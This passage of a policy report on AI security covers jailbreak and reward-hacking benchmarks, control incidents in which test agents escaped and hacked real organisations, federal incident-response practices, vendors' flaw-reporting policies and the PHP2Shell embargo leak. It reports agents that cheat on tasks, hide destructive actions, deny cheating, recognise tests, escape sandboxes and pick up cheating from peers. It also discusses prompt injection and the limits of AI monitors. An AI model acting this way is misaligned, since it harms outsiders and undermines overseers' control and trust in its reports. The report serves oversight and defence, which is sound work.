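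In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much it would cost to reliably get each to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. A price has an advantage over a percentage because a company can compare it with what an attacker would gain.

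FAR.AI published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" along with the leaderboard. It lists only defences that at least some developers already run in their products, so a developer can hardly object that the defences are impossible. But a company can install a defence badly, so a list of defences also needs a test to show that they work.

The table compares these documents.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Duty to test | Defined method | Pass mark |
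|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | In force, voluntary | Yes | No | No |
| NIST Cyber SI Profile | Draft | No | No | No |
| NIST control overlays | Early outline | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published guidance | No | No | No |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | Trial version | No | Yes | No |
| FAR.AI leaderboard | Public since July | No | Yes | A list of defences instead |

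### What Gray Swan's common test found

The security company Gray Swan launched a larger set of common tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in early December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Each model faces 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent was asked to free up space in a file store shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

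Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and four models with publicly available weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1%. A buyer told only that each vendor had tested its model could not have known about these differences.

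Cheating rates also differed a good deal between versions from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. ETSI recommends retesting after a major update, and these gaps are a good reason to require it, since a result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

A model that rarely cheats may still be easy to attack, because tests of cheating, unlike tests of prompt injection, involve no attacker. The agent finds the shortcut by itself. The accountancy firm's assistant could do every task its users set honestly and still send out tax records because it mistook hidden text for a user's request. Faisal reports that the models ranked differently on Gray Swan's separate benchmark for indirect prompt injection, where Google's newest models were among the strongest. Cheating rates are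 more relevant to control incidents, since an agent that ignores its operator's limits to finish a task may also ignore the limits of its test environment.

The tracker has weaknesses as a model for a baseline. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes the items hard for outsiders to check. The company pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, including some that it ranks.

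### Why a pass mark is hard to set

Before regulators and vendors could turn one of these tests into a requirement, with a maximum rate of successful attacks, they would have to deal with attackers who adapt. A fixed test contains only known attacks, but a real attacker can study the product and design a new one. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an AI agent for which the rate of successful attacks was 0.00% in a commissioned test of prompt injection. A researcher's targeted attack then worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

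If 300 independent attack attempts all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks drawn from the same pool is below 1%. That bound does not apply to attacks from outside the pool.

Updating a test's attacks can also change whether a model passes. In the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the security vendor F5's regular scores for AI models, one build of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 fell from 91.03 to 73.31 between editions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 91.49 to 74.73. A named build does not normally change after release, so the test probably became harder. With a pass mark of 80, both models would have passed in one edition and failed in the next. A baseline would have to state whether an old pass expires when the attacks change.

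The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of attacks. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. Gray Swan reported success rates per attempt from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attacker with an 11.4% success rate therefore has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. At 0.3%, it takes about 230 attempts to reach a 50% chance. A script can make that many in minutes unless the vendor limits them.

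Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failure and some are much more skilled than others. Only 1,179 of the contestants broke anything. The calculation still shows how the same weakness can produce very different reported success rates. Faisal reports that attacks on the Nvidia model succeeded 94.3% of the time on the benchmark for indirect prompt injection, apparently counting an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts worked. A pass mark would be almost meaningless without the number of attempts.

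AI models also behave differently from one run to the next, so any measured rate has a margin of error. Gray Swan ran each variant of its cheating scenarios five times, and the 4.1% rate for Claude Opus 5.5 had a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The model would pass a test with a 5% limit, though its true rate could easily be above that. A stricter rule could require the top of the interval to be below 5%. Vendors would then need more runs to show that a model with a low true rate meets the limit, and testing would cost more.

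Small changes to a test can change the result by more than chance does. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess to show its "ability". The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. Depending on how strict the judge is, the first result could be called cheating or a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. The pass mark would therefore have to specify the exact wording of every task.

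The number of agents in a test matters too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging thousands of messages. If a vendor tested one agent and then sold teams of them, the test score would not describe its product.

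Finally, models increasingly recognise tests. An invented company with three employees and one exposed password looks like an exercise, and a model that recognises it as one may behave more carefully than it would in real use, which makes its score misleading. Testers can make the scenario more realistic, but this can put outsiders at risk. Irregular's made-up company name, for example, turned out to match a real domain. The next section considers how to limit that risk.

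A model can also spoil a test by cheating. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. Someone therefore has to read the test records before anyone relies on the score.

Common tests can still be useful. A baseline could start by standardizing the test method and requiring vendors to publish the result with the model version, the attacks, the number of attempts and the margin of error. Buyers could then set their own limits. An accountancy firm protecting tax records would presumably want a lower limit than a shop whose chatbot only recommends shoes.

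### Too many standards, or different jobs?

People often complain that AI security standards are fragmented, and the reference list in ETSI's EN 304 223 suggests why. The standard cites 25 other documents from agencies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, the G7, and companies including Google, Amazon, Cisco and OpenAI. Twelve of them appear under the principle on secure design alone. The documents also divide responsibilities differently. ETSI's "system operator" can be a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act but may become a "provider" by changing the system, so a small vendor may have to spend part of its security budget working out which terms apply to it.

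When NIST launched its overlays, its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* described them as complementing the agency's other work on AI and cybersecurity. Keeping the documents separate makes some sense. A taxonomy gives testers a vocabulary, a profile helps managers decide what to work on first, and an overlay specifies which controls engineers should install. One document that did all three would be long, and few people would need most of it.

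*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how they compare across models. There is also no agreed way to judge or compare defences against prompt injection. Merging the existing documents would not help, because none of them contains the tests needed.

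Another argument for keeping the documents separate is that they go out of date at different speeds. *AI security standard 27090* complains that work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The work took four years. A duty to test can still be valid after such a delay, but a list of attacks drawn up in 2022 would have missed most current attacks on AI agents. The list therefore belongs in a document that its editors can change within weeks.

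## What rules should apply when a security test can harm outsiders?

A hacking test is meant to show the worst an AI agent could do, so testers often give the agent hacking tools and weaken the safeguards that would normally make it refuse. If the agent escapes, it can affect people who never agreed to take part. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that by October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites.

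On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. Johnson calls them the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the environments where companies test AI models. Epoch AI, the research group whose website Trajectory Labs' agents had probed, has proposed a shorter list of minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent, active monitoring and full reporting. The two proposals overlap a good deal, but only Epoch's lists consent as a separate item.

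### Ten practices in five stages

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards as a particular concern. The agencies add that the practices may also suit deployers. The table lists all ten practices, with a case from 2026 in which each stage mattered.

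| Stage | Practices | A case in which it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. | Irregular's engineers made up a company name that matched a real domain |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitoring tools. | Anthropic took about three months to notice Claude's April break-in |
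| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity. | OpenAI's staff on call advised that a test could continue after an alert on 27 June |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. | OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and its agents reached the internet the next day |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal after 84 days |

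Technical preparation is mostly ordinary security practice. Agents get only the access their task needs, their instructions state what is off limits, and staff have a quick way to stop them. The agencies also tell designers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. An agent in a hacking test is looking for mistakes, such as a badly configured server, that may go unnoticed for years in an ordinary office.

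The controls also need testing, and the agencies recommend that both people and AI systems try to defeat them. They would allow AI systems to do so only where an agent that escaped the controls during a test could not harm critical systems.

The agencies recommend drills, criteria for recognising an incident, and a channel for outsiders to report one. Outsiders sometimes see the evidence first, as Hugging Face did in July. A developer could publish an address for such reports at almost no cost.

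Staff need to plan how to preserve evidence before anything goes wrong. The agencies recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, which limits what an agent can leave behind for the next one. But deleting a temporary machine also deletes its logs, so staff have to copy them elsewhere first and keep the copies long enough. Anthropic found its January break-in in August and would have missed it if it had deleted transcripts after 90 days.

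Johnson reports that the agencies want companies to have policies on when to take a model or a test offline. They also want executives, once briefed on the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This would have been relevant to OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests on 7 July. Waiting for an executive could delay an urgent shutdown, so a baseline could let anyone on duty stop a test and require an executive's approval only to restart it.

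### What counts as a control incident

In a control incident, as the agencies define it, one or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. These actions compromise an explicit or implicit policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

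Suppose a developer copies a real web shop onto a private network and tells an agent to break into the copy. The agent finds a way onto the internet, logs in to the real shop with a password from the copy, and downloads customers' orders. This is a control incident, because the agent broke the limit on its task and nobody told it to. It is also a cybersecurity incident, because the agent compromised the confidentiality of the shop's data without lawful authority.

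Suppose the agent has permission to read software manuals online. An attacker has hidden an instruction in one of them to send any passwords to a web address, and the agent obeys. This is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the agencies treat actions caused by an attacker's prompt injection as instructed. They treat the actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, the same way.

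The exclusion makes sense if the category is meant to help find the right repair, even though the developer wanted neither outcome. In the first case, the developer has to work out why its agent ignored a limit. In the second, it has to work out how the attacker's text reached the agent and why the agent trusted it, and there is also an attacker to find.

In both cases, however, the shop needs a warning if the leaked password also opens its real system. Investigators may need days to find the hidden instruction and decide which kind of incident it was. A baseline should therefore make the duty to warn depend on the risk to the outsider, so that the warning doesn't have to wait until the incident is classified.

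Careful investigators could disagree about how to classify some real cases. For example, Gemini broke into three companies during Irregular's test, but it is unclear whether this was a control incident. If Gemini attacked a target that its instructions named, the operator had arguably directed the attack, and the break-in was not a control incident. Google's view that no misalignment occurred fits this reading. On the other hand, the test was implicitly limited to simulated targets, and the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a human introduced.

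In groups of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, one agent may propose a break-in and another may carry it out, without an order from the operator or an outside attacker. The agencies' term "uninstructed" probably covers this, but it would help if they said so explicitly.

A control near miss is an event that could have become a control incident but didn't. In the web shop example, the agent might try to reach the real shop's login page, only for the developer's network filter to stop it. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident can include an imminent threat, so the developer might have to log the same event as both a control near miss and a cybersecurity incident.

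The press release announcing the practices (NSA, 2026) defines control incidents more loosely, as significant actions by agents that have real-world impacts and are "outside of the user's intent". This definition seems to include prompt injection, which the longer one excludes, because an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction also acts outside the user's intent. If "real-world" means outside the company, the definition may also leave out events inside a developer's own network, such as the takeover of OpenAI's internal server. A baseline should use the longer definition, because events inside a company's network can be the first warning of a break-in elsewhere.

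### Severity scores and other unfinished work

The definition applies only to "significant" actions, and the agencies do not yet have a common scale for significance. They note that severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, and that some of the ten practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. They list severity scores as future work and advise each organisation to set its own until then.

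A company that scores its own incidents can conclude in good faith that a practice does not apply to it. The State Department, for instance, might have given the visa applications a higher score than Anthropic did, since Anthropic judged their impact minimal. A common scale could start with facts that both sides can check, such as whether the agent entered an outside system, obtained private data, changed anything, or continued after being blocked.

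The agencies' list of future work also includes red teaming with AI where critical systems could be at risk. NIST has a longer programme, which goes back to the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Raunak and Cihon explained at the workshop on 14 May 2026 that the plan called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine in the public and private sectors.

More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere took part in that workshop. Internal Report 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*, which NIST announced on 2 November, describes their views. It covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's plans now include new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, and work on monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information.

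NIST also plans to revise Special Publication 800-61, its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. In NIST's workshop programme (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that every phase of the guide's response cycle needs rethinking when the target is a model, a training pipeline or an autonomous agent. Containment usually means shutting out an intruder, but in a control incident the developer has to contain its own escaped agent while that agent is inside someone else's system.

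NIST has been slow to revise the guide. According to Nelson, it issued the guide in 2004 and published revisions in 2012 and 2025. The joint practices came out as version 1.0 about five months after the workshop. A short document like this is a better place for advice on agents while the field is changing so fast, and the general guide can later adopt the advice that lasts.

### Consent, monitoring and full reporting

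Epoch's three standards are easier to remember than the ten federal practices, and an evaluator with only a few staff could plausibly adopt them. They differ most from the federal document on informed consent. On a natural reading, an evaluator would need permission from a system's owner before letting an agent act on the system, and the owner would need to know what the agent might do. None of the ten federal practices is about consent. The closest advice is to give agents clear rules of engagement and to restrict their network access, where possible to an approved list. Under that advice, a tester could add someone else's website to the list without asking the owner.

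Human penetration testers already get a client's written agreement on which systems they may attack and when. Applying the same rule to every website that an agent reads would be impractical, since nobody asks permission to open a public page. Testers could instead need permission only when an agent acts on a system, for example by submitting a form, logging in, uploading a file or getting around a block. Under that rule, the visa applications and the tip to Philadelphia's police would have needed permission, although neither required hacking.

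Consent covers only the systems a tester intends an agent to enter, but most of the 2026 break-ins involved systems that nobody intended an agent to enter. The other two standards have to cover those cases, so evaluators also need to monitor what their agents do.

The federal practices on detection cover much the same ground as Epoch's active monitoring. The volume of data makes this monitoring difficult. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in tests because there is so much data to sift. A person reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 4,000 years to read the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search, and 77 years to read the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged.

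AI monitoring is therefore hard to avoid, but Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying on it alone. People could check the monitor by, for example, mixing records of staged break-ins with real records and counting how many of the staged break-ins it misses. New kinds of break-in might still get past it, so staff would have to keep adding examples, and someone also has to act on the alerts.

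The agencies distinguish between reporting to affected parties, to government and to the public. Epoch's standard of full reporting is simpler, and it makes it harder to tell one audience about an incident and not another. But full reporting should not mean giving everyone every detail. A victim may need to know which password an agent used, but publishing it would invite another break-in. A baseline could require evaluators to report every incident while allowing them to give each audience different details.

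Evaluators that are independent of a developer can still cause incidents, as Irregular and Trajectory Labs did. Independence does help when someone has to investigate an incident. The agencies recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies do not use established incident response firms.

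More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that addresses part of this criticism. The signatories want all frontier AI companies to let outside evaluators from several organisations, with different expertise, work inside the company. They say no AI company should own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on what they find. They also want evaluators to disclose what access they had. That would help readers judge an inquiry like the one at OpenAI, which focused on a single week.

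### Are victims left exposed?

In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) contends that the federal document leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies did write mainly for the organisations that run the agents. That is not a fault in itself, because outsiders gain most when a break-in is prevented, and only the developer can prevent it. The harder test of the document is what its last three practices offer victims once prevention has failed.

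Practice 8 deals directly with victims. Its wording is more demanding than practice 9's, because developers are to "coordinate" with affected parties but only to "notify" government. But practice 8 is voluntary, so a victim cannot insist on it. Even a general duty to coordinate would have changed little in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic did tell the affected government bodies, but not until months after the event. Deadlines would have helped those bodies more.

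The order of the stages could add to the delay, because reporting comes last, after recovery. A developer that followed the stages in order would restart its own agents before warning anyone. The agencies do not intend this, since they want organisations to apply the practices throughout an incident. A baseline could make this clear by requiring a first warning to victims during the response stage and a fuller account later.

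Victims also need evidence that only the developer has. The security training organisation SANS asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or could only say that they had found no sign of it. A victim's own logs often support only the second claim. The agent's transcript may show each command it ran, which would help the victim work out where to look and what to replace. Practice 5 has the developer collect and keep such records, and a baseline could also require the developer to share the relevant parts with the victim.

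Notifying government (practice 9) can help when a developer knows that its agent reached a system but cannot tell who owns it. It is less clear which government the developer should notify first when the agent's operator is American and the victim is Australian. Publication (practice 10) can reach victims whom nobody has identified. For instance, anyone who had installed Claude's malicious package from PyPI could check their computers once they knew its name. Some victims prefer to stay anonymous, as several of the organisations in Anthropic's October disclosure did, but a developer can usually publish the technical traces without naming the victims.

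The objection is strongest on what victims should do for themselves and who should pay. SANS asks whether a company's response plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. It also asks whether the company could switch to AI capacity it controls if its model provider refused to process its files during an incident. The ten practices are not a guide for victims, and none is devoted to compensation. A deployer could write some of this into its contract with a vendor, but the baseline itself would have to set the terms for a stranger whose website an agent happens to find, because the stranger has no contract.

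## How do AI vendors treat flaws that outsiders report?

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI product often has no contract with its vendor. Whether anyone reads her report, fixes the flaw or threatens to sue her depends largely on the vendor's own policy, if it has one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found no channel for such reports at 36% of them.

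### Five steps, and where AI strains them

Coordinated disclosure of an ordinary software flaw has five steps: reporting the flaw, triaging it, fixing it, assigning it an identifier and publishing it. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the process from the inside for PHP, the programming language used by more than 70% of websites by some estimates.

To report a PHP flaw, the finder fills in a private form. The most useful reports contain the shortest script that triggers the problem, name the PHP version and operating system, and explain what an attacker controls and gains. The team can then run the script and reproduce the crash. An AI flaw may appear only some of the time. Suppose a hidden instruction makes an accountancy firm's assistant leak a file in 15% of attempts. A vendor that tries it five times has a 44% chance of seeing no leak, and may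 close the report as impossible to reproduce. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) therefore recommends that a report on a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears.

To triage a report, a member of the PHP team tries to reproduce the problem and checks it against a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or not reproducible, about seven for every CVE. Such a policy is harder to write for an AI product, because a false or offensive answer comes from the same process as a good one.

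Programmers can usually change the faulty code so that the old attack stops working altogether. The developer of a language model can retrain it or filter its inputs, but that may only reduce leaks from 15% of attempts to 1%. Some flaws in ordinary software are also hard to fix. A PHP developer saw the first signs of a serious memory flaw in 2024, but every repair the team considered had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. Work stalled and restarted for months, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

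The PHP team assigns its own CVE identifiers, while projects that rely on GitHub for theirs may wait weeks. The CVE record lists the versions that users should replace. No single vendor can list everything that a shared AI flaw affects. Piao and colleagues point out that some vendors do not disclose whose model they use.

**Publication.** PHP publishes its advisory together with the fix, so users can update at once. If several AI models share a flaw, the first developer to publish may give attackers a method that still works on the others. Staying silent can also do harm, because customers can sometimes protect themselves before there is a fix. The accountancy firm could cut off the assistant's access to client files, but only if it knew that it needed to.

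### Which vendors accept reports

Piao and colleagues drew their sample from the market research firm Gartner's lists of products in nine AI categories, merging entries from the same company. The sample included OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Huawei, but no companies that merely put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they looked for a reporting channel in security.txt files (a standard way for websites to list security contacts), on three bug bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the vendor's own site.

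The researchers found a channel for reporting flaws at 168 vendors. About 40% of the whole sample paid for valid reports and 16% accepted reports without paying, while another 21 vendors offered little more than an email address. Whether a vendor had a channel varied widely with its size and type of business. Only 8% of companies that provide models had none, compared with 68% of those that sell data science platforms.

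Piao and colleagues then sorted the vendors by their approach to AI flaws:

| Group | Vendors | Share | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain what they want. 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI to an ordinary policy. Eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel. |
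| Silent | 115 | 44% | Their policies do not mention AI, though 49 use a bounty platform whose form has a category for it. |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | 96 have no channel at all. Seven, including Tripadvisor, refuse AI reports. |

The label "restrictive" suggests too much hostility, since only seven vendors had decided to turn AI reports away. Vendors whose policies do not mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy, yet it fixed a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code through its agent. A researcher could not have known in advance that Cursor would accept the report.

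### Which flaws are in scope

A policy's scope is the list of products and problems that the vendor will consider. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI flaws explicitly, so the counts for each kind of flaw are small:

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authority | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
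| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Percentages based on these counts can be misleadingly reassuring. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases, but that is ten mentions among 264 vendors, or under 4%.

The way a researcher describes a flaw may affect whether a vendor's policy covers it. The leak at the accountancy firm could be reported as a prompt injection, which four policies exclude, or as access to data without permission, which none exclude. Piao and colleagues found that vendors most consistently accepted flaws defined by the security rule they break. A baseline could likewise define scope by what an attacker can do to someone else's data, money or systems, so that it would not need a new entry for each new kind of attack.

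Vendors give several reasons for their limits. Eight vendors excluded flaws without a demonstrable impact, seven excluded behaviour that they expect from a model, and five cited problems that nobody can reproduce reliably. Google argues in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI said in its policy that model security issues were unsuited to a bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

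These reasons justify refusing to pay for reports better than they justify ignoring them. A company that paid for every invented fact would soon have more claims than it could check. But a developer could still use a thousand unpaid reports of the same dangerous medical answer to decide where to concentrate its training. Google's argument about sessions also fails for an agent that can send email or log in to other systems, because a user who jailbreaks it can harm other people.

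Of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to the vendors, 41% concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The comparison is rough because the incidents come from a database that relies on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot's offensive answer than a flaw that a vendor quietly fixes. Piao and colleagues recommend separate channels for safety reports, rather than asking vendors to treat these problems as vulnerabilities, and enough data sharing for outsiders to study the harm.

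Of the 33 bounties with public rates for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

### How far policies lag behind

Researchers were asking in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure, and the public record of AI incidents goes back to at least 2012. The first policy in the sample to mention AI was Tripadvisor's, which excluded the company's AI product from its bounty in December 2018.

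Vendors took longer to accept reports of some flaws than of others. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample clearly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. Researchers had shown by 2019 that specially chosen text could manipulate a language model's output, and the software company Asana was inviting reports of prompt injection in 2020.

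A late policy does not prove that a vendor ignored AI flaws, since the vendor may have accepted reports under general terms or found the flaws itself. Vendors have also been catching up. Of the AI mentions that Piao and colleagues found in policies, 70% dated from 2023 and 2024, compared with about 45% of the incidents and research papers. Their data end in August 2025, so the share of vendors with a policy on AI flaws may well have risen since.

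### Protecting people who look for flaws

A vendor's policy can also discourage researchers from looking for flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy, argues that a developer's own staff and paid contractors cannot find every flaw. Longpre and Appel, two of its authors, summarise its proposals.

The first is legal protection. Many terms of service ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a strict reading of either could cover ordinary safety research. Someone who writes a script to send the accountancy assistant 200 test emails may have broken the terms before she finds anything. The paper includes legal wording that vendors can use to create a safe harbour. The vendor publishes rules for testing and promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke them. In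 the accountancy case, the rules might allow automated tests on a trial account but require the researcher to stop if she sees a real client's records.

The paper also proposes flaw bounties, which would extend bug bounties beyond security to safety and trustworthiness. Finders could report anonymously and still discuss the problem with the vendor while it works on a fix, which is hard to do through a plain email address. A Disclosure Coordination Center would take in reports in a standard form and pass them to every affected developer, host and deployer. FLARE-AI later addressed how to route these reports.

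Some vendors had parts of this in place by August 2025. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. Anthropic invited reports on model safety, Google had a separate programme for reports of product abuse, and the travel company Skyscanner gave researchers a sample query for testing AI bias. It is unclear how many of these vendors were responding to the paper. A safe harbour clause written for website hacking also may not cover experiments on a model's behaviour.

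A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. If the vendor of the accountancy assistant promises not to sue but the developer of the underlying model does not, the developer could still take action against the researcher over her 200 emails. A baseline would therefore help most if both companies adopted the same wording and the assistant's vendor checked that its own contract with the developer allowed such testing.

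### The PHP leak of October 2026

AI makes it harder to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, because someone who hears a rumour about the flaw may now be able to find it overnight. PHP's security team faced this problem in October 2026.

Work to repair the PHP memory flaw had stalled in 2024. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands on a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. The PHP Foundation then made the fix its top priority, and PHP released it on 21 October, 71 days after the reports, along with a fix for a related flaw. People called the two flaws PHP2Shell.

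Some of the time went to work other than programming. The PHP project publishes source code, but most users get PHP from distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which needed time to prepare their own versions. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare were writing rules to block attacks on sites that would be slow to update. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) also describes how OpenAI and the security firm Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team did not know how to reach.

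The secret held until about two days before the planned release. Then rumours appeared on social media, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, as Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. A forum user who did not know about the restrictions also revealed the news, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, but could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

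At 07:41 UTC on 21 October the security company Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, published repaired copies of PHP, more than six hours before everyone else. Anyone could then compare the old and new versions to work out the flaw. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying that Chainguard had found the flaw in one night with a leading AI model and a basic prompt on 16 October, after a researcher mentioned only that something was coming in PHP. He also said that other companies in the disclosure group had confirmed attacks, which can justify an early release under disclosure guidelines.

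Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that those companies had seen only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws, and that Chainguard had acted without talking to the PHP team. Nearly 100 vendors had been keeping to the agreed date. Barnes (2026) sides with Adermann in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, arguing that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

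The evidence on attacks fits Adermann's account better but does not settle the matter. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. The PHP Foundation had found no working exploit by the release. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts on the company's decoy servers between 21 and 28 October. Two succeeded, both on 28 October.

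Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers went on to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries. That is far less damage than many people feared on 21 October, when companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. We cannot tell from the small number of known break-ins, because the emergency measures may have kept it small.

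People caused the leak through a careless video, loose talk and a disputed decision. But if Lorenc's account is right, AI had already made secrecy much less effective, because Chainguard found the flaw knowing only the product's name. An attacker who heard the same rumour could have tried the same thing. A disclosure group therefore has to treat even the fact that a fix is coming as sensitive.

Two days after releasing the fix, PHP disclosed another, less serious flaw that it had not yet patched, and advised users to switch off the affected feature. By 19 November, PHP had patched seven critical flaws, including one that the October fix had not completely closed, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

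### More flaws than anyone can fix

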